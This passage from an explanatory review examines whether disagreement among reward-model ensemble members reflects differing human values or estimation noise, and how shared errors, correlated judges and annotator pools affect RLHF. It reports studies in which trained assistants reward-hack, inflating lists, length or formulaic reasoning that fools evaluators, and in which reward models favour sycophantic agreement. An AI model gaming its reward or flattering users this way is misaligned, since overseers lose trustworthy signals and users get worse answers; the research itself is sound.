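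Sometimes more data of the same kind cannot settle a conflict at all. Imagine that in every training pair one answer is both more accurate and longer than the other, by one unit each. The labels then determine only the sum of the weights on accuracy and length. If the sum is 2, three members could fit the data equally well:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Margin of a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one |
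|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

The last member scores the long, inaccurate answer higher, and a million more labels on similar pairs would not correct this. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the reward. Comparisons between short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones would resolve the conflict quickly, because nearly all informed people would choose the accurate answer.

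The same gap could occur with the two qualities in the short-story example. If the more candid feedback in the training data was always also the kinder feedback, members could end up with any weighting from pure candour to pure kindness. Such an ensemble would resemble Wang's, and its members would disagree about some comparisons that really are open. But the range of weightings would depend on which comparisons the developer had failed to collect, so it would include absurd weightings as well as defensible ones. Collecting the missing comparisons would also pull all members towards the one weighting that best fits the pooled choices, whether or not other weightings were permissible.

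### Disagreement as a guide to mistakes

If ensemble members disagree because they lack information, their disagreement should at least indicate where a reward model is likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a language model with 417 million parameters. Each ensemble member had a new, randomly initialized head and resampled data, but all started from the same pretrained model.

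Gleave and Irving first tried active learning. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the human label for the most informative one, until it had 4,096 labels. One version chose the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. Another picked a member at random and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. A third chose the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50/50. None of them produced a more accurate reward model than choosing comparisons at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the third failed because it favours pairs with very noisy labels, where one more label adds little.

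Active learning can fail for reasons unrelated to the ensemble, such as when all the comparisons are about equally informative, so they also ran a test where the true probabilities were known. They trained an "oracle" model on all the human labels, drew new labels from its predicted probabilities, and trained ensembles on part of the data. They could then compare each ensemble's error with the variance between its members. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so the variance explained at most about 13 percent of the differences in error. Resampling the data helped slightly, but the improvement was within the margin of error. The ensembles' average predictions were still well calibrated. When the predicted chance that people would prefer a summary was 70 percent, they preferred it about 70 percent of the time.

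Gleave and Irving attributed the similarity between ensemble members to their shared pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because members stay close to this starting point, which also keeps them close to each other. Gleave and Irving suggested training several smaller language models from scratch instead. Their explanation fits earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where researchers trained reward models from scratch and active learning with ensembles helped in about three-quarters of the tasks. But Gleave and Irving did not compare shared with separate pretraining, and their 2022 result covers only summarisation with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. It does show that low variance between fine-tuned members is weak evidence that their predictions are right.

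### Ten heads on one backbone

The strongest claim that disagreement has to do with preferences comes from a study of ten reward models with the same settings and training data. In the 2025 version, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the researchers concluded that the disagreement "reflects meaningful variance in learned preferences, rather than superficial noise". They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. The current version of the study, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, gives these average variances across the ten models, on a scale from 1 to 20:

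| Part of RewardBench | Variance of the better answer's score | Variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Much of the variance in the scores has no effect on rankings. If the models' errors on the two answers were independent and equally large, the margin between the answers' scores would have twice the variance of a single score. On reasoning, the margin has about 1 percent of that variance, so nearly all the variation is a constant that each model adds to both answers. On chat, the figure is 28 percent. The researchers based their claim on this remaining variance, which rules out constants as the only difference between the models but does not show that the models learned different preferences.

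The training procedure suggests a simpler explanation. The ten models are linear heads on one frozen backbone, with 20,480 trainable numbers between them. The researchers first trained the backbone with a single head, then added nine more heads and trained all ten together for half a pass through about 50,000 comparisons. All ten were therefore trained on the same labels in the same order during this stage. On a frozen backbone, the Bradley–Terry loss for a linear head is convex, so it has no separate local minima where different heads could end up. With enough training, all ten would give nearly the same margins on pairs like those in the data. The differences after half a pass must come largely from the heads' random starting values and the original head's extra training.

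For heads that differ at random, the variance of the margin also depends on how far apart the backbone places the two answers. The heads will disagree little about two programs that differ by one line, even if one of them crashes, and a lot about two very different replies, even if everybody prefers the same one. This may partly explain why the heads disagreed so little on reasoning. In the study's opening example, all ten models scored a correct answer to the question of who created Superman, and their scores varied widely even though the example involves no conflict of values.

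In the current version, Banerjee and colleagues still describe the spread in the margins as "genuine disagreement about preferences". But they attribute it to the "statistical and stochastic nature of training", and in their mathematics they assume a single true reward that each model estimates with random error. The published variances do not show how often two heads ranked a pair in opposite orders, because that also depends on the average margin. For example, with a variance of 0.09 and an average margin of 1, fewer than one head in 1,000 would reverse the ranking.

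In a second experiment, Banerjee and colleagues found it useful to treat the spread between heads as a measure of error. They put 20 heads on a small Llama model and trained the backbone along with them. The heads judged poorly, agreeing with only 58.6 percent of held-out human labels on average. The researchers then trained a larger assistant, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards divided by the variance between heads, so that rewards counted for less when the heads disagreed. When they allowed the assistant to drift furthest from its starting point, it ended up worse than it began in 4.7 percent of cases, according to a separate reward model trained on human preferences. The figure was 64.3 percent with ordinary rewards and 62.3 percent when they subtracted a multiple of the variance instead. On a smaller assistant, dividing by the variance reduced the risk from 37.8 to 24.7 percent. Giving less weight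 to rewards on which the heads differ makes sense if the differences are mistakes, and these results support that reading.

### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* found that the quality of the uncertainty estimates depended heavily on how the researchers built the model. If members disagreed because a comparison was open, different ways of building an ensemble should instead flag roughly the same comparisons. The researchers compared ensembles of small neural-network heads, ensembles of low-rank adapters, dropout, and a linear head with a Laplace posterior. They trained each on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench. The choice of starting model mattered most, and methods with a frozen backbone did much better if the backbone had already been trained as a reward model. The Laplace posterior scored highest in most settings but fell behind the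 ensemble of heads on one dataset.

The amount of disagreement also depends on computational shortcuts. To save time, the researchers left the weights σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) out of the Laplace formula. In the 60/40 example, this omission would reduce the standard deviation of the margin from 1/√(0.24n) to 1/√n, and the share of posterior samples favouring B after ten labels from 26.5 to 10 percent. A developer can widen the resulting intervals with a scaling factor, as *RewardUQ* does, but one factor cannot correct the intervals for every pair if the omitted weights differ between pairs.

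*RewardUQ* scores methods against a benchmark's labels and was not designed to detect plurality. It counts a prediction as confident when the score intervals of the two answers do not overlap, which is the interval-dominance test from Troffaes. A method gains points for confident predictions that match the label and loses points for those that do not. Even when informed people could reasonably disagree about a pair, a method earns nothing for leaving it undecided and gains points for confidently choosing the labelled answer.

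Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used another test that assumes a correct score. Each method ranked the test answers by uncertainty, and the researchers measured its accuracy on the more certain half. The baseline was a random half. R² is the share of the variation in the true scores that a model's predictions explain:

| Method | HelpSteer, R² | UltraFeedback, R² | PKU-SafeRLHF, R² |
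|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The ensemble selected answers that it could score more accurately, but R² rose only modestly. Its mean squared error on UltraFeedback fell much more, from 1.481 to 0.473. Together, these results imply that the variance of the true scores in the selected half was only about 40 percent of that in a random half. Most of the drop in error therefore came from selecting answers with similar scores, which are easier to predict.

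Pan and colleagues' own method predicts a range that should contain an answer's score 90 percent of the time, rather than using an ensemble. This range can be wide because the labels are scattered or because data are scarce. Other reward models, such as those in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), learn to predict the spread of annotators' preferences directly.

### Correlations with human disagreement

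*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared image classifiers' uncertainty with human disagreement on two benchmarks with several annotators per image. A single model's uncertainty had correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 with human disagreement. Disagreement between several comparably good models was only a modestly better predictor.

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) found a stronger link in facial expression data. It trained an ensemble on one emotion label per face and compared the ensemble's predictions with the votes of several annotators. Disagreement between members had a rank correlation of 0.586 with disagreement between annotators. The average uncertainty within members had a higher correlation, at 0.657. Images unlike the training data mostly produced high disagreement between members, whereas ambiguous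 faces mostly produced high uncertainty within individual members.

Estimation noise alone can produce a correlation above 0.586, as in the 60/40 example, so a correlation of that size does not show that the members partly represent different people's views. If a share p of n annotators chooses A, the variance of the estimates of p across posterior samples is about p(1 − p)/n. For any n, this variance is largest when people are evenly split and falls as they approach agreement. If every pair had the same number of labels, ranking the pairs by disagreement between samples would therefore give the same order as ranking them by disagreement between people. The rank correlation would be 1 even with 10,000 labels per pair, when almost no sample prefers the option chosen by a 40 percent minority.

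## Errors that all members share

Estimation noise can make members disagree about a comparison that every informed person would find clear. A shared error is the opposite failure and is harder to notice. All the members rank B above A, so the unanimity rule accepts the ranking, but A is better.

Suppose again that each of five members errs on 10 percent of clear comparisons. If the errors are independent, all five are wrong together once in 100,000 comparisons, so a unanimous ranking is almost certainly correct. Now suppose that half of each member's errors are mistakes that every member makes. The five members are then unanimous on about 77 percent of clear comparisons, and about 6 percent of those unanimous rankings are wrong. With 20 members, about 13 percent are wrong. Adding members makes unanimous rankings less reliable in this example, because it becomes more likely that at least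 one member's independent error will prevent a correct unanimous ranking, while the shared mistakes stay unanimous.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested how far different seeds protect against shared errors. They pretrained a T5 language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles without contradicting them.

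On ordinary test data, the 25 models performed about equally well. The largest models for Reddit summaries matched 71.4 percent of human labels on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The models differed much more in which answer they ranked first. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models ranked different summaries first 43 percent of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 60 percent of the time if they came from different runs.

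When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave the winner an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave the same summary 2.63, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. About 0.25 points of the original score were therefore specific to one fine-tuning run, and another 0.28 to one pretraining run. The remaining 2.35 could reflect real quality or an error common to all 25 models, and comparing the models cannot separate the two.

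The ensembles averaged their members' scores, and those with five members from different pretraining runs did best. The win rate below is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected answer above an answer from the original assistant.

| Task | Single model | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
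| Helpful replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same labels as the members, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those labels. Ensembles still beat single models. But after reinforcement learning, the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answer. The win rate fell as the assistant moved further from its starting point, a problem the larger reward model had partly hidden because it was trained on the members' data.

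Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific hacks in the assistants' answers and found five:

| Task | Change during reinforcement learning | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful replies | Lists rose to about 50% of answers | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did the longest passage copied from the post | Preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more |
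| News summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers | None, because the labels concerned factual consistency |

The ensembles did not prevent any of the five changes. Assistants trained against individual members also wrote longer Reddit summaries and shorter news summaries, so the members largely agreed about these changes. They agreed less about lists, which reached about 50 percent with the ensemble and with three of its five members. A stricter rule than averaging might have prevented some of the increase in lists.

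Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a developer who counted them in the training data would have found nothing wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between preferred and rejected, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the assistant toward those distant answers, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

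### Newer and larger models

The experiment used models that are small by current standards, but newer and larger reward models still share errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader at the time. All five tended to score a confident wrong answer above the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure." Hedging a correct answer the same way lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. If these five models formed an ensemble, they would usually agree in rewarding false confidence.

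On grade-school mathematics problems, the oldest of the five models favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. An ensemble of only the newer models could therefore share a bias against long answers. Adding the older model would make the members disagree about length, but the disagreement would reflect opposite mistakes rather than a conflict of values.

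Sycophancy, agreeing with users when they are wrong, is also widespread. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared 64 answers that agreed with a user's misconception to 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score, and the rates were similar across model architectures. Similar rates do not prove that the models fail on the same prompts. If five models each failed independently on 35 percent of prompts, all five would fail on only about 0.5 percent.

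Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether evaluators from different model families make up for each other's errors. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems and rewarded it according to how confidently four language models answered yes to the question "Is the answer correct?". Three of these evaluators were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the fourth was the Qwen model itself. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The Qwen model had begun producing formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong. In similar runs with only the Qwen model as evaluator, its typical tricks were repeating the final answer and calling it the only logical conclusion. The evaluators were general language models rather than trained reward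 models, but the failure is the same as in the 2023 experiment.

### Common and member-specific error

Afrin and Shihab explain mathematically why an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. After putting all the members' scores on a common scale, they write member j's score for answer a as

score_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a).

Here q(a) is the answer's true quality and b_j is a constant that member j adds to every answer to the prompt. The error e_j(a) varies from answer to answer. In the simplest case it has two independent parts:

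e_j(a) = c(a) + u_j(a).

Each member j's error has a part c(a) that all members share and a part u_j(a) specific to that member. Suppose A is better than B by 1 point, but the shared error favours B by 2 points. Without specific errors, each member would score B 1 point above A. If the specific errors never shift this gap by more than half a point, every member ranks B first.

Disagreement depends only on the specific part. The average score of J members contains the error c(a) plus the average of the u_j(a). If we subtract this average score from one member's score, both q(a) and c(a) cancel. Leaving aside the constants b_j, the two variances are:

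variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Two five-member ensembles with equally accurate members show how misleading disagreement can be:

| | Mostly common error | Mostly specific error |
|---|---|---|
| Var(c) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Var(u) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Variance of the average score's error | 0.92 | 0.28 |

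In the ensemble whose error is mostly specific to individual members, the members disagree nine times as much, but their average score is far more accurate. This helps explain the weak relationship between variance and error that Gleave and Irving found.

The same formulas show how much an extra member is worth. Let ρ be the correlation between two members' errors, which in this model is Var(c) divided by the total error variance. The average of J members is then as accurate as the average of

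J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

members with independent errors. This is the effective number of members, a formula that statisticians have long used for surveys in which people from the same area give similar answers. With ρ = 0.5, four members count as 4 / 2.5 = 1.6, and a hundred count as 100 / 50.5 = 1.98. No ensemble with that correlation can count as more than 1/ρ = 2.

### Correlated errors across model families

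Measurements so far suggest that choosing members from different companies reduces ρ only a little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven model families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 models with uncorrelated errors.

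A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but with independent errors the expected number is less than one. They gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of these unanimous labels were wrong. On RewardBench's pairs of answers, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent models. Their majority vote was right on 92.7 percent of comparisons there, while the best single model was right on 95.5 percent.

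Kohli counts a model as wrong when it disagrees with the most common human label, which is open to objection when people hold different values. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, nine models that side with the 45 count as making a shared error, even though their reading may be reasonable. Kohli acknowledges that the most common label is not always correct. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7 independent models, so ambiguity cannot explain most of the correlation.

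Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company (about 0.44 on average) than between models from different companies (about 0.39). The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9. The best models were wrong on many of the same hard items.

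Larger surveys also find that models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On another with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models with the same developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models, even those from different developers.

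Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and comparing only models from different developers. When language models acted as judges, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If this trend continues, replacing an ensemble's members with better ones will reduce the number of errors, but disagreement between members will reveal a smaller share of those that remain.

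Models were still making the same errors in October 2026. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

Most of these results come from questions with one correct answer, and most of the models were general language models. Reward-model ensembles could behave differently, but their members usually share a starting model and all their labels, so they have more in common than models from rival companies do.

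### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Kohli needed human labels to measure the correlation, and Afrin and Shihab prove that some outside information of this kind is unavoidable. Their proof takes only a few lines. Let h(a) be any function of the answers that averages zero over the candidates for a prompt. Add h(a) to the true quality of every answer and subtract it from every member's error. Each member's score is then

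(q(a) + h(a)) + b_j + (e_j(a) − h(a)) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a),

which is the score it gave before. All the scores stay the same, but the common error has changed from c(a) to c(a) − h(a). Since h could be almost anything, the scores are compatible with almost any common error.

For example, suppose h(a) is larger for longer answers. The members may be measuring quality accurately because longer answers really are better, or length may make no difference and every member may overrate it. The members' scores are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from them, such as their variance or rankings, can distinguish the two. Adding members would not help, because the same h cancels in each new score.

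A developer can address shared errors by making an assumption about their structure or by obtaining an independent measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. Checked answers make good anchors, and a small number can help a lot. In another experiment with the Qwen model as its own evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1 percent of the problems. Accuracy then declined only slightly during long training instead of collapsing.

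If we estimate each member's error by subtracting the anchor's score from the member's score, any error in the anchor enters every estimate and looks exactly like an error that all the members share. Kim and colleagues faced this problem when they compared language models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. But both deviations include any idiosyncrasy of the human rater, so the figure may exaggerate how much the models have in common.

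Afrin and Shihab suggest using two anchors whose errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. They measure one set of deviations from each anchor, then compute the covariance between the two sets. Each anchor's error appears in only one set, so it drops out of the covariance on average. In simulated data with known errors, this method recovered the true variance almost exactly. The method fails if the anchors share an error, for example because both are reward models trained on similar data.

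### Results from real ensembles

Afrin and Shihab tested their account on real reward models, with mixed results. Their first audit used four models from three families and measured their errors against a fifth model from another family. The four counted as only about 1.5 independent models. By Afrin and Shihab's own argument, errors in the fifth model could have made this number too low.

The audit also compared one member with an ensemble of four at selecting the best of 32 answers. With answers from one small language model, the single member overrated its chosen answer by 1.19 and the ensemble by 0.80. The quality lost by not choosing the best available answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62. Results were similar with answers from a second language model. But Afrin and Shihab tried only one ensemble of four, so the improvement could have come from its particular members rather than from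 its size.

A second audit removed this weakness by testing all 31 combinations of five reward models on mathematics problems with known answers. On average, all five together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. Afrin and Shihab also compared the plain average with five other rules, including the worst-case rule and a method that models hidden causes of shared error. None reliably chose correct answers more often than the plain average. The plain average found a correct answer for 10 percent of the 120 test problems and the worst-case rule for 10.8 percent. This evidence is weak because the language model that produced the answers was right only about 3 percent of the time, so many problems had no correct answer to choose.

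Two further attempts were inconclusive. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit on the errors a search could exploit, but when estimated from 80 pairs of answers, it was never tighter than the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs. They also ran a pilot to test whether choosing preference data by disagreement produced a better assistant, but its three training runs were too few to tell.

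The two anchors, held-out reward models from different families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. This is the most troubling result for questions of value, because a developer can check a mathematics answer without the anchors but has no such check for feedback on a short story.

### Why optimisation finds shared errors

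A shared error that affects a few unusual answers may do little harm while the ensemble only scores ordinary ones. Once a developer optimises against the ensemble, those answers become the likely winners. Suppose that quality has variance 1 across the candidate answers, and that the common and member-specific errors each have variance 0.5. If all three are independent and normally distributed, the winner's lead over the average candidate divides in proportion to the variances:

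| Members | From quality | From common error | From specific errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 62% | 31% | 8% |
| 100 | 66% | 33% | 0.3% |

A larger ensemble selects better answers because errors specific to individual members average out. But the members share nearly all the error that remains, so neither their agreement on which answer is best nor the worst-case rule protects against it.

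Searching more answers makes the problem worse. If v is the variance of the average score's error, Afrin and Shihab show that when an ensemble picks the best of K answers, it overrates its choice by at most

√(2v log K)

on average, apart from any constant the members add to all their scores. Their proof requires that very large errors be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. If each member's error has variance 1 and ρ is 0.5, the limit for a single model choosing among 16 answers is 2.35. A hundred members reduce it to 1.67, but if they choose among 256 answers, it rises again to 2.37. The larger search has used up the benefit of 99 extra members. The formula is only an upper limit, so actual errors may be smaller.

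Reinforcement learning can exploit an error much more strongly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known result about training with a penalty of weight λ for drifting from the original assistant. The ideal outcome multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two equally good answers were equally likely before training, and a shared error adds 1 point to the score of one of them. After training, that answer is e^(1/λ) times as likely as the other. This ratio is close to 1 when the penalty is strong, but it grows quickly as the penalty weakens, so the same error can come to dominate the assistant's behaviour. The ratio is 2.7 when λ is 1, 7.4 when λ is 0.5, and 148 when λ is 0.2.

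Monteiro Paes and colleagues also analyze ensembles that average the scores of members drawn independently from a training procedure. They prove that as the number of members n increases, the quality of the trained assistant's answers approaches the level it would reach if trained on the average reward function the procedure produces. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. A large enough ensemble is therefore as good as the true reward when this average equals the true reward, but adding members doesn't remove errors the procedure tends to make, such as overrating lists.

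The theorem requires bounded scores and an assistant that optimises perfectly, and the paper includes no experiments with ensembles. The theorem is still consistent with results from 2023, in which ensembles improved on single models but remained vulnerable to the hacks their members had in common.

Shared errors are difficult to remove one feature at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias redirects optimisation towards others, because reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. It cites an experiment in which correcting for length weakened the link between length and reward, but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

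### Agreement within a narrow pool of annotators

Members can also agree because they have learned from the same people. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that longer answers are over-represented among the answers that annotators choose. Every member trained on such data can therefore learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and changing the seed cannot prevent this because the pattern is in the labels.

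The starting model can add its own value bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of openly available language models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same amount of preference data from the same source. All members of an ensemble built on one of these models would share its bias. Mixing the two could make members disagree about values, but the disagreement would come from how two companies trained their language models, so it would not be evidence that both rankings are permissible.

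With preference data, an apparent shared error may be the honest view of an unrepresentative group. Suppose that an assistant's users are divided equally between two communities. In the first, 80 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and in the second, only 20 percent do. The users as a whole are split 50/50. If 90 percent of the annotators come from the first community, A wins 74 percent of the labels:

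0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

With just 100 labels, practically every posterior sample ranks A above B, and further labels from the same pool would only strengthen that agreement.

The members are right if they are supposed to represent what these annotators prefer, but they share an error if they are supposed to represent what the users prefer, because they predict a clear preference where the users are evenly split. If informed people in both communities have good reasons for their choices, the comparison should count as undecided.

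The developer cannot tell from the members' scores which of these cases applies, for the same reason that they cannot detect a shared preference for length from the scores. To find out, they would have to know who gave which labels, and would need labels from enough people in the second community to see that their preferences differ.

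## What human disagreement contains and how to separate it from estimation noise

Most published preference datasets give one combined label for each pair of answers, so a developer cannot tell who disagreed or how strongly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and studied the pairs on which annotators preferred different answers.

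### How often annotators disagree

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each labeled by four annotators. The annotators could choose either answer or a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

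A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Careless labelling alone could produce figures of this size. Suppose four annotators all prefer A, but each independently picks B by mistake 10 percent of the time. All four labels then match on 66 percent of pairs (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴), so about a third of pairs contain some disagreement. To tell whether the disagreement reflects values, we need to know what the annotators disagreed about and whether they would give the same labels again.

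### What the annotators disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
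| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' mistakes. But the causes they list differ in what would resolve the disagreement. One prompt asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's qualities, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Annotators who disagree about these answers may have only guessed differently at what the user wanted, which the user could clarify in a sentence. Errors are similar, since most annotators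 who missed a false statement would change their label once someone pointed it out.

Two readers may prefer answers of different lengths even if both know everything relevant to the question. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one assistant wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. A disagreement over which answer is better would be value plurality in the broad sense, but a fairly harmless kind, because an assistant can adjust the length for each reader.

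Refusals come closer to what people usually mean by a conflict of values. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer listed some and the other replied that there are none. The causes involving refusals, whether one answer refuses or both refuse in different ways, add up to at most 41 percent of MultiPref's diverging pairs, or 16 percent of all its pairs. The same sum for HelpSteer2 is 4 percent of diverging pairs and about 1 percent of all pairs. The prompts probably explain much of this gap, because some of MultiPref's came from a dataset about harmful requests. The amount of moral disagreement in a preference dataset therefore depends heavily on which prompts its developers included.

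The list is also limited as evidence of what causes disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues classified only diverging pairs. The shares do not show how often two answers differ in length or format when annotators agree. If one answer was much longer in 38 percent of the agreed pairs too, length would explain little of the disagreement in MultiPref.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" only for plausible differences in labelling, not for errors such as slips of attention. A reader can usually think of a plausible reason for either label, but the annotator may not have had that reason in mind.

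### What reward models do with divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and compared their margins on divided and undivided pairs. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from majority labels. Its average margin between the two answers was 1.57 when no annotator opposed the majority's choice and 1.22 when annotators diverged. When each answer had an annotator who significantly preferred it, the margin was 1.34, which is closer to the margin for unopposed choices than to the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. An assistant trained with this model would learn to favour one answer in a sharply divided pair almost as strongly as an answer that nobody opposed.

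Training on majority labels makes this likely, because a three-to-two vote and a five-to-nothing vote produce the same label. Training a Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's label in MultiPref lowered its confidence, not just on divided pairs but also on pairs without dissent, where its average probability for the answer it favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

The researchers also tested whether a small margin predicts that annotators will be sharply divided. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair of the other kind. Every ordinary reward model they tested scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ties are one likely reason, because answers that everybody finds equally good also have small margins.

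General-purpose language models used as judges also tend to declare a winner even when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, one such judge did so on 73.8 percent of diverging pairs, about as often as on pairs without dissent (73.1 percent). Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their own model rated most divisive. On 21 of them, some assistants complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time.

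Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the underlying problem hidden context, meaning information that affects people's labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. If half the annotators value candour and half value kindness, the model receives the same input for the weak short story whichever group labelled it, and has to fit both sets of labels with one score per answer.

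They proposed a distributional reward model, which predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. If the distributions have means μ and standard deviations s, then

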